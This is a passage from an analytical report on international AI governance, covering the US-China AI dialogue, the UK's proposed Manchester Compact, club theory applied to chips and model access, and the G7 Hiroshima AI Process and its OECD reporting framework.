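The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no rule on military uses of AI. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that the technology "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this recommendation to Xi alone. The only new agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for what both governments call a constructive relationship of strategic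 stability.

The omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong, since governments often leave points out of their summaries. But China has made no public commitment that others could hold it to. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was much narrower but firmer, because both governments published it. More than a week after Shenzhen, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

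### Membership and consultation

The dialogue fits the principle of membership based on power better than the six-member concert that Haass and Kupchan designed, since it includes only the two governments with companies at the frontier. But having only two members makes disputes harder to handle. When Prussia claimed Saxony, the other powers could press it together. If China or the United States broke an understanding about AI, no third member could side with the injured government or offer to mediate, and that government could only retaliate or leave.

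Russia takes part in some great-power consultation but not in this dialogue. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported that the three leaders reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks in November, despite their divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade. A wider concert may be forming on other subjects. A concert on frontier AI would gain more from including the states that control the chip supply chain than from including Russia.

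The Chinese and US leaders have consulted often. They met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they plan a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The September visit led to work on a memorandum about crisis communication between the two militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw these working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

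Regular consultation on AI is still limited. The two announcements scheduled no exchange after November 2026, and it is uncertain whether that one took place. Four summits in a year depend heavily on the two men's personal relations. A standing dialogue would survive a quarrel between them more easily, provided that officials kept meeting when they had nothing to announce. The Concert's admirers think this practice distinguished it from ordinary summitry.

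### Restraint

The two governments have so far promised to talk about AI, but not to refrain from building or releasing anything. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

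Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres whose computing power Chinese companies rent. At the meeting, Trump and Xi held hands and hugged briefly, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Concert powers also competed, so rivalry over chips does not rule out a concert. The talks fall short of one because there is no field of AI in which each side has visibly given something up.

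The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions comes nearest to a concert. It may partly enforce itself, because no leader wants software to start a war they did not choose. But if Chinese commanders believed that American systems could act in seconds without waiting for approval, they would have a reason to remove their own people from the process, and they could do so by changing software that no foreigner can see. A commander could also comply in name only by having an officer approve every recommendation without reading it. Checking compliance would require each military to show the other how its command systems work, which is among their most closely guarded secrets.

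Some other forms of restraint would be easier to check. A promise not to release models with certain hacking skills could be partly checked, because outsiders can test public models, though not those that a company or an army keeps for itself. A limit on the computing power used in a single training run would need inspectors or monitoring devices in data centres, along the lines Bremmer and Suleyman proposed. The United States would have to let foreigners or a neutral body into private companies' data centres, which hold customer data and the companies' most valuable models. China would have to show how many advanced chips it has, including smuggled ones.

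No government has agreed to any such limit or inspection. Exchanging test methods, which Bessent expected to begin, would be useful preparation, because two sides that measure hacking skill differently cannot agree on a limit. But a side that shares a good test of whether a model can break into a power grid also shows the other side something about how to do it, so each has a reason to share only its less valuable tests.

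### Whether each side accepts the other

In his study of the Concert's founders, Kissinger used legitimacy to mean agreement about workable arrangements and about which aims and methods are permissible. A legitimate order in this sense requires that no power be so dissatisfied that it wants to overturn the whole arrangement, but the powers need not approve of each other's governments.

China has asked for this kind of recognition as a great power. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States had both the capability and the responsibility to govern AI well together, and should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Under this approach, the two states would prepare rules for everyone and presumably inform the others afterwards.

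The two governments describe the basis of their relationship almost identically, except that China adds respect. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May visit bases the relationship of strategic stability on "fairness and reciprocity", while Xi in Shenzhen named respect, fairness and reciprocity. After the September visit, Wang explained that each side should respect the other's sovereignty and territorial integrity, its choice of social system and its core interests (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026).

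China counts Taiwan among its core interests. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks, Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, which is less than China wants. An American government that fully accepted Wang's definition would have to treat Taiwan, the main source of the world's AI chips, as a Chinese internal matter and stop criticising how the Communist Party uses AI at home.

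Each leader therefore accepts the other in a limited way, as someone he must deal with, and Trump has been warmer in public than his predecessors were. Bessent told his New York audience that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, and he wants the United States to depend less on China without cutting economic ties. This limited acceptance is probably enough for an incident channel. Inspections would require more, because each side would be letting the other into its most sensitive facilities while still trying to outcompete it.

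### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to take the question of human control to a larger group. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

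G20 membership largely reflects economic weight, so it matches power in AI less closely than a meeting of two powers does. But the G20 includes more of the chip supply chain. South Korea and Japan are members, the European Union represents the Netherlands, and only Taiwan is missing. India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union would help write the rules, which would ease some of the resentment that a two-power arrangement invites. Leaders meet every year and officials more often, and members do not have to approve of each other's political systems.

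Restraint is again the weak point. Xi, Bessent and Burnham have all endorsed human control, but almost any government can do that if the term means only that a person is somewhere in charge. Disclosure of incidents would go further, and a common definition drafted for the G20 could give the US-China channel the threshold it lacks. Independent checks would be the hardest part, because they raise the same questions about access as inspection does and about twenty governments would be negotiating them.

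The G20 acts by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so the United States or China could block the text, or sign it and change nothing. Britain has also not yet written independent checks on AI developers into its own law, and other governments could reasonably ask why they should accept such checks first. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

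## What a club can offer its members, and when they join

The G20 and the US-China dialogue can do little to a government that ignores them. A club depends on having benefits it can withhold, and economists have studied when these are enough to make people or states join and stay.

### From swimming pools to carbon prices

The American economist James Buchanan founded the theory of clubs with his 1965 article "An Economic Theory of Clubs". Economists then tended to study either private goods, such as sandwiches, where one person's use leaves less for others, or pure public goods, such as clean air, which serve everybody at once and which nobody can be prevented from using. Buchanan studied the goods in between. Essential Scholars (2023), a series of guides to economists' work, explains his idea with a swimming pool. People who want to swim but do not think a pool of their own is worth the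 cost share one. Each new member lowers the others' bills but makes the pool more crowded. The club has reached its best size when the saving from one more swimmer no longer makes up for the added crowding.

Safety from AI accidents is close to a pure public good. If the United States makes its companies test their models more carefully, Brazil is safer whether or not it has signed anything. A club therefore cannot attract members with safety alone and must also offer something that outsiders cannot get. Crowding can limit the value of those benefits. When advanced chips are scarce, a chip sold to one member is a chip that another cannot buy, so members share priority access to a limited supply. News of an unrepaired software flaw is easy to pass on, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

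William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, applied the theory to states. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) tries to solve the problem of free-riding, which means enjoying a public good without helping to pay for it. Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide. In the paper's simplest model, a country with a tenth of the world's output suffers a tenth of the damage, so a government that considers only its own interest will charge polluters $2.50 a tonne. The average price across all countries is then the global damage per tonne multiplied by the sum of their squared shares of world output. That sum is about 0.12 for the real world economy, so countries acting alone make roughly an eighth of the effort that would be best for them together.

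By the same reasoning, a government that would bear a quarter of the damage from a global AI accident has reason to take only about a quarter of the worthwhile precautions. It may well take fewer, because caution can also make it fall behind in the race.

Voluntary agreements do only slightly better in the model. If all countries are identical, the only stable agreements have two or three members, because each new member raises the effort expected of everyone and so raises the reward for leaving. A two-member arrangement such as the American-Chinese dialogue is about the size the theory predicts when members have nothing to withhold from outsiders.

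Nordhaus proposed that members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a penalty tariff at the same percentage on every import from non-members. Others had suggested duties based on the carbon emitted in making each product, but he found that these would cover too little trade to persuade countries to join. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so such a duty would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

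Nordhaus tested the penalty tariff in a simulation that divided the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. Each region compared the cost of cutting emissions with the climate damage it would avoid and the effect of tariffs on its income. He ran 44 versions, one for each combination of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10%. He counted a club as stable only if no group of regions could do better by joining or leaving together.

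| Carbon price per tonne | Penalty tariff | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable membership |

A higher carbon price makes cutting emissions much more expensive but doesn't raise the cost of paying the tariff. At $100 a tonne, most regions preferred to pay the tariff. At medium tariff rates, so few regions joined that the world's average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target. An AI club would probably face the same trade-off. Benefits that persuade a state to share its test results might not persuade it to halt a training run that it thinks will decide its standing as a great power.

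Nordhaus also calculated whether the United States would gain by joining at a price of $25 and a tariff of 4%, assuming that the other rich countries had joined. Without the tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With the tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Most of that gain comes from the tariffs it would charge countries still outside, so the gain would shrink as they joined.

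Nordhaus's model is more favourable to clubs than the real politics of AI in three ways. A small tariff benefits the country that charges it, but a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sales. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, because governments would amend trade law to forbid it. He warns, however, that linking climate policy to trade could damage the trading system. Finally, the states in his model care only about their own income, whereas a real government might reject a deal that made both countries richer if it let a rival pull ahead.

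### When a state gains by joining

An example with invented numbers shows why founding a club is harder than enlarging one. Suppose a state loses 6 by following the rules, through safety tests, slower releases and inspections. It gains 2 from the safety its own precautions create. Each other member adds 1 in members-only benefits, such as early warnings or access to its market. The state benefits from other states' precautions whether or not it joins, so they don't affect its decision.

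With n other members, the state's gain from joining is 2 + n − 6, or n − 4. It loses 4 if it joins alone, breaks even with four others, and gains only with at least five. Membership is worth less if outsiders can get good open-weight models for free. If each other member then adds only half as much, the gain is 2 + n/2 − 6, and the state needs at least nine others to gain from joining.

| Other members | Gain from joining | Gain if open-weight models halve the benefit |
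|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | +1 | −1.5 |
| 8 | +4 | 0 |
| 9 | +5 | +0.5 |

Six states that joined on the same day would each gain 1, but if they were invited one at a time, they might never form a club. A treaty can avoid this problem by imposing no obligations until enough states have ratified it. The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect only after 55 countries producing at least 55% of emissions had joined. Such a threshold protects the founders, but it can also give each indispensable state a veto. The treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and it has still not done so thirty years after it opened for signature.

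A rich sponsor could instead compensate the early members. If each state considers only the existing members when deciding whether to join, the sponsor must pay 4 to the first, 3 to the second, 2 to the third and 1 to the fourth, a total of 10. If the benefit were halved, the total would be 18. Members could also penalise outsiders, as in Nordhaus's club. If each member imposed a penalty of 1 on every outsider, a state would gain by joining once the club had three members.

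In practice, some states bring more benefit than others. If the United States brought a benefit of 4, because of its chips and models, another state would need only one ordinary member besides the United States to make joining worthwhile. Starting with the states that control scarce goods is therefore much quicker than recruiting many ordinary members, though it leaves everyone else dependent on a single member.

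### Chips and rented computing power

Most proposals rely on chips as the good a club would offer its members. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares chips with nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states with a certified system of AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. The United States already coordinates with partners on chip supply chains through Pax Silica, a group it launched in 2025.

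Smuggled chips still get past the barrier and form part of China's stock. Exclusion also affects only future sales, because governments can't easily recall installed chips, which keep working for years. Belfield adds that his whole approach assumes progress will continue to depend mainly on ever more compute. If developers learned to train frontier models with far less, the right to buy chips would be a weaker reason to accept inspections.

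Rented computing power is easier to cut off, because a data centre operator can close an account within minutes. The US restriction of November 2026 on overseas data centres relies on this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses access to such centres entirely. This second-hand estimate suggests that rented computing power is valuable even to a strong developer.

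A Chinese company might still rent through an intermediary in a third country, so enforcement depends on operators finding out who their customers really are. Banks already have to do this, and several proposals would extend the duty to cloud companies.

The November rule does not create a club, however, because it depends on the customer's nationality. Chinese companies remain subject to it even if they submit to safety tests or Beijing regulates AI more strictly. Unless Washington uses the licences to reward such steps, the rule encourages China to find other suppliers without giving it a reason to change its policy. Washington could turn the restriction into a club good by offering chips in return for verified safety rules, but this would help Chinese developers catch up.

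### Access to the strongest models

Access to a model fits Buchanan's idea better than a chip does, because one member's use takes only computing time from the others. The clearest example so far is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, though its members are organisations, not states. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to organisations that maintain important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also received access.

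The first partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. In June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. Like a club, the project sets conditions for entry, gives its members a shared benefit and excludes others.

Outsiders still receive much of the benefit. When a partner repairs a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries with no partner. This gives outsiders less reason to join. Only partners, however, learn of the flaws early and get the chance to search their own private code. Repairs have lagged behind discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger,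 and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

The advantage of membership has also narrowed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted model of November 2026 and the public Claude Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. The public version has safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas such as hacking and biology. On a test of scientific research, the restricted version scored 75.3% and the public one 74.6%. Most businesses and universities would therefore gain almost nothing from membership, while people who defend networks or study dangerous diseases could gain a great deal.

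Members also accept conditions. Anthropic keeps their exchanges with its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor them for misuse. A foreign cyber-defence agency might be reluctant to leave a record of its weak points with an American company. Anthropic is preparing a system that would keep the records on the customer's own computers, which could ease this worry.

A restricted model's lead does not last long either. In June Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. By October outsiders could download GLM-5.3, which had written working attacks in Epoch AI's Firefox test. A club that offered access to restricted models would need a better model every few months to keep its members interested.

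### Security help, markets and money

Security help would appeal most to states without a frontier developer of their own. A club could test models for them, or warn them about a serious flaw before it became public. But such a warning is useful only while it stays secret, and fifty governments are unlikely to keep a secret for long. Expert advice is easier to reserve for members, because a club decides where to send its staff.

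Governments can exclude sellers from their markets by law. The EU's AI Act already bars systems that break its rules, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites it as a precedent for using trade as an inducement. A ban is easiest to enforce against a company with European offices, customers and bank accounts, and much less effective against an open-weight model that people download and run themselves. Few states have a market big enough for the threat of exclusion to matter, so the United States, the EU and China would provide most of the market access a club could offer.

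Governments could also offer a share of the profits from AI. Money is easy to withhold from outsiders, but hard to raise because the profits belong to companies and their shareholders. A government would have to tax those profits or pay the companies to serve foreigners, and its legislature would have to approve the spending repeatedly. Each new recipient also costs the donors more or leaves less for the others, so existing recipients would have a reason to keep newcomers out.

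*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds joint development of frontier models as a possible inducement to join. It lists persuading states to take part among the main difficulties for any body that sets AI standards.

### Three proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for using trade. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. A state would pass if its laws and regulators met agreed minimum standards. In one version, the state would have to license every model trained with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twenty times that many operations, so the rule would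 now cover many models unless the organisation raised the limit.

Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips and other inputs. The organisation would make it easier for small states to qualify by monitoring their companies for them. Trager and colleagues take this from the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping. After the aviation body audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train its officials.

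Their most original idea is that a state might have to write the trade limits into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing rule-breakers usually invites free-riding too, because the government that imposes a penalty bears a cost while the others share the benefit. Under this plan, penalties would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to stop them.

Trager and colleagues admit that the same design could fail abruptly, because one important state's departure could lead others to leave. In the joining example, each member of a club of six gains 1. If one leaves, the other five break even. If a second leaves, the remaining four each lose 1 and have a reason to leave too.

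In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the organisation and use its trade rules to draw in other countries. This is plausible if the founders have the largest markets. But the import ban has the same weakness that Nordhaus found in duties based on carbon content. If it covered only AI products, most countries would lose few exports by staying out. A ban on everything made with AI's help would cover most of world trade, and customs officers could not tell which model had written a supplier's software. The limits on chip exports look much more practical. The plan also leaves out military AI, on the ground that agreement there would be slower.

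In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), a legal researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, proposes a club whose members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and keep chips and high-risk models away from states that stayed out. The title recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its democratic allies, which contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, would form the core, and most states willing to accept the rules could join. Experts from a central organisation and from other member states would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

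Poorer members could choose their benefits, such as subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe worries that a state might collect chips and trained models and then leave with them. Reserved capacity in another member's data centre would avoid this, because the host could switch it off. He also accepts that chips have many more harmless uses than enriched uranium. Losing access to them would therefore hurt an excluded country's ordinary economy, which strengthens the incentive to join but also makes the exclusion harder to justify.

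Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended a conditional AI safety treaty. Public AI safety institutes would examine each model above a set amount of training compute during its development, and accredited auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause the model's development. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI. It would need both the United States and China to be effective.

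Scholefield and colleagues prefer trade and a share of the benefits over joint research as inducements. They cite a study that found treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement.

These inducements suit the many states that lack frontier AI better than they suit the United States and China, the two states the treaty most needs. The United States already has the best chips and models, so a club can offer it little apart from other states' restraint and continued access to their markets and factories. China would want chips, but American policy is to withhold them regardless of China's safety rules. Members would also have to give up more under the treaty than under O'Keefe's plan, because a government could lose its lead by pausing. The treaty is like a Nordhaus climate club with a high carbon price, and it would need correspondingly large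 rewards or penalties.

### Substitutes, rivals and withdrawal

Any club good loses value once outsiders can get something similar. Access to models is especially vulnerable because of open-weight releases. Chips are safer for now, because Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's and a new chip industry takes years to build. A club that relied mainly on hardware would have more time to grow than one that relied on access to models. But a government that expects to be cut off from chips has a strong reason to pay for its own factories, even if their chips are worse and more expensive.

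Coercion can also lead outsiders to organise. O'Keefe expects his club to compete with Chinese technology offered on easier terms, and China has begun to propose its own export controls. If a rival bloc punished each state that joined the club by cutting off trade worth 2, a state in the joining example would need seven other members instead of five. Nordhaus avoids this difficulty by ruling out retaliation, which nobody could do for AI. Outsiders may also see limits on chip sales as a cartel protecting its profits, and join the rival bloc out of resentment as well as interest. Offering benefits provokes outsiders less than imposing penalties, but costs the members more.

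Members face a different danger, because the richest of them can withdraw the goods. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

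The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fable 5 then returned worldwide, but Anthropic announced the return of Mythos 5 only for a group of American organisations. The interruption affected citizens of allied countries as well as rivals, in the same month that Anthropic was extending Project Glasswing abroad. A state deciding whether to build its hospitals or tax system around American models now has to consider that it could lose them suddenly, for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

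That risk lowers the value of joining. If members expect to lose the benefits a quarter of the time, each other member is worth 0.75 instead of 1, and a state needs six others instead of five to gain from joining. The danger is greater in a club built around one rich member. Suppose a state joined because the United States provided benefits worth 4 and one other member provided benefits worth 1, for a net gain of 1. If the United States withdrew its benefits, the state would have a net loss of 3 while it kept to the rules.

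A cautious state would therefore prefer chips on its own soil to an account in an American data centre, but it could keep those chips after breaking the rules. A benefit that is easier to take back works better as a penalty, though a prudent government will depend on it less.

O'Keefe suggests that members adopt formal procedures to restrain the more powerful states from acting unilaterally. A notice period, or a duty to consult before cutting anyone off, would make American goods more dependable. The American government would have to follow such a rule even when it believed, as it did in June, that its national security required immediate action.

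## The G7 Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Since 2023, its governments have been writing rules for companies that build frontier AI through the Hiroshima AI Process, named after the city where they began. They do not back these rules with trade penalties or restrictions on technology, so the process is a good test of how much a small group can achieve when it has almost nothing to withhold.

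### From the summit to the code

Japan held the G7's rotating presidency in 2023. At the G7 summit that May, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the leaders agreed to start the Process (Nordot, 2024). On 30 October they published a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct, both for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Both list the same eleven actions, and the code explains each in more detail.

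Before releasing a system, a developer should test it for serious dangers, including whether it can help make biological weapons, hack computer systems or copy itself. After release, the developer should watch for misuse and weaknesses. It should also publish what the system can and cannot do, share information about incidents with governments and other companies, adopt and publish a policy on managing risk, protect its models from theft, and label AI-generated content where it can. The other four actions concern safety research, work on problems such as climate change and disease, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

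Under the code, companies should not build systems that pose unacceptable risks, but the G7 gave no test for identifying them, which leaves that judgement to developers. It also set no level of computing power above which the code applies, and no penalty for breaking it. These omissions help explain how the governments finished in five months. The EU, by comparison, proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and brought it into force in August 2024, with most of the duties starting later.

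### What a developer reports, and to whom

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where mostly rich democracies compare their policies, to find a way to monitor the code. The request covered only organisations that chose to apply the code, according to the UK government (2024). After a pilot, the OECD opened a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists thirteen companies that promised to take part from the start, six American and seven Japanese. All thirteen filed reports, though the OECD published Amazon's more than six months after the April deadline.

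A reporting company fills in a questionnaire based on the code's eleven actions. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the questionnaire's seven areas: identifying risks, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and advancing human and global interests. In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which also covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. OECD (2026) describes it as simpler for small businesses. Companies now answer the questions that fit their role, whether they train models, build applications or only use AI.

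The OECD publishes each report in full under the company's name. Its staff do not check, screen or edit the answers, and the OECD warns that by listing a report it does not endorse the company's practices or certify that the company follows the code. It also tells companies that filing a report does not count as compliance with any other rules, so a report does not excuse anyone from the AI Act. OECD analysts study the reports from time to time, and customers, competitors, journalists and regulators can read them at any time.

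A company that answers vaguely risks only the poor opinion of people who read its report closely, and one that files no report is left off a list that few people consult. The OECD invites companies to update their reports every year, but there are no consequences for not doing so.

### Who has filed

The OECD published 19 reports in April 2025 and had published 25 by the end of that year. Under version 2.0 it published 31 on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. The leading developers fall into three groups: those that file regularly, those that filed once or promised to, and those that have not taken part.

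| Developer | First round (2025) | Version 2.0 (to the end of November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Filed | Filed |
| Cohere (Canada) | Did not file | Filed |
| Amazon | Filed late | Pledged in May, had not filed |
| Mistral AI (France) | Did not file | Pledged in May, had not filed |
| Meta, xAI | Did not file | Had not filed |
| Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai | Did not file | Had not filed |

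The rise from 25 reports to 35 is less impressive than it appears. Only 16 of the first 25 organisations filed again, and SoftBank was among the nine that did not. Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, and France held the G7 presidency that year. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers. A South Korean preparatory school has filed in both rounds. Cohere is the only newcomer known chiefly for training its own large models. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) pointed out that the number of companies in Japan, which founded the Process, was seven in both April 2025 and October 2026.

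In May 2026, more than 50 organisations promised to complete the new questionnaire, but only about 20 of them had done so six months later.

Meta, Mistral and the Chinese companies have no public Hiroshima reports, though they have released many of the most widely used open-weight models. Nobody can recall these models after release, so the code's advice to test before release is most important for their developers.

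### What the reports contain and whether they change anything

The OECD published its first analysis in September 2025, when it had 20 reports. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) carries the press release. Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways to find and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Large technology companies were ahead, especially in assessing risks to society. Few companies outside that group used watermarks or similar tools to show where AI-generated content came from.

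These findings are based on what companies wrote about themselves. The analysts could compare answers but could not verify whether a company had run the tests it described or acted on the results. Companies with good practices to report are also the most likely to volunteer, so the reports probably make the industry look more careful than it is.

There is little evidence that reporting has changed conduct. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications records that participants saw several internal benefits in preparing their reports. This is plausible, since answering questions about security and governance together requires the responsible departments to talk to each other. But participants have reason to speak well of a scheme they joined, and their feedback does not mention any company delaying a model or adding a test because of the code.

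The frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published a policy for handling dangerous capabilities by May 2024, nine months before the OECD opened its questionnaire, so their reports mostly describe work they were already doing. Reporting is more likely to change practices at smaller companies that had never written such a policy, though their models are less dangerous.

Researchers can now test a little better whether the questionnaire changes what companies do, because 16 organisations have filed twice. If a company reported no outside testing in 2025 and described some in 2026, the questionnaire might have contributed. The comparison is harder because the new version has different questions. The EU's rules for general-purpose models also took effect in August 2025, between the two rounds, so a change in a European company's answers could easily be due to the law.

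### Kananaskis, Evian and the American position

At the Kananaskis summit in Canada in June 2025, the leaders wrote 2,157 words on AI and other digital subjects, more than at any earlier summit, according to G7 France: The Évian Summit's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*. Their main concern was getting businesses to use AI. Their statement, "AI for Prosperity", included a plan for wider adoption, and its section on trust was based on the Hiroshima Process, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the American advocacy group CAIDP. President Trump's administration accepted the statement four months after refusing to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris.

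In Paris in May 2026, the digital ministers, including the American representative, commended the revised questionnaire and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" in the declaration published by the G7 (2026). At the Evian summit in June, the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima Process. They adopted nine statements, none of them devoted to AI, and dealt with frontier models in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In it they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and asked cyber experts to share more information.

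By then the other members had a more pressing worry, because days before the Evian summit the United States had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI", according to Chan's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reported that leaders at the summit discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners" could use advanced American models. The voluntary code could not secure access for these governments, because it covers how companies should manage risk and gives no one a right to their products.

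France tried to build a stronger arrangement. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, announced that several democracies would develop a platform for setting common standards on frontier models and sharing security information. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about a new international safety organisation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

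The ministers met online on 20 October, with the United States present. France, as chair, issued a statement on the need for a converging approach to risks and incidents. One option was a high-level group to connect the four existing G7 channels for digital policy, cybersecurity, financial regulators' cyber work and cyber diplomacy, but the ministers did not decide to create it. The statement listed the Hiroshima questionnaire among the existing tools they could use, along with technical standards bodies and the international network of government AI testing institutes.

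On 9 November France gathered signatures for a firmer text, the Paris Call. Its signatories want national authorities to oversee developers' compliance with safety standards, with independent outside evaluation. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Five G7 states, including Japan and the United States, had not signed, though companies from all five had. The list was still open, so others may have joined later.

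The United States has therefore stayed in the Hiroshima Process but avoided anything stricter. It has had little reason to leave, since the Process imposes no duties on its companies, and five of the best-known American developers have filed at least one report. It has concentrated on other efforts, such as a nine-government accord to protect AI supply chains from risks involving China, which EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reported in November. In January 2027 the United States takes over the G7 presidency, which sets the agenda. Without a push from Washington, the OECD could go on collecting reports, but the French and Canadian plans for something stronger would probably stall.

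### The Friends Group and the missing club good

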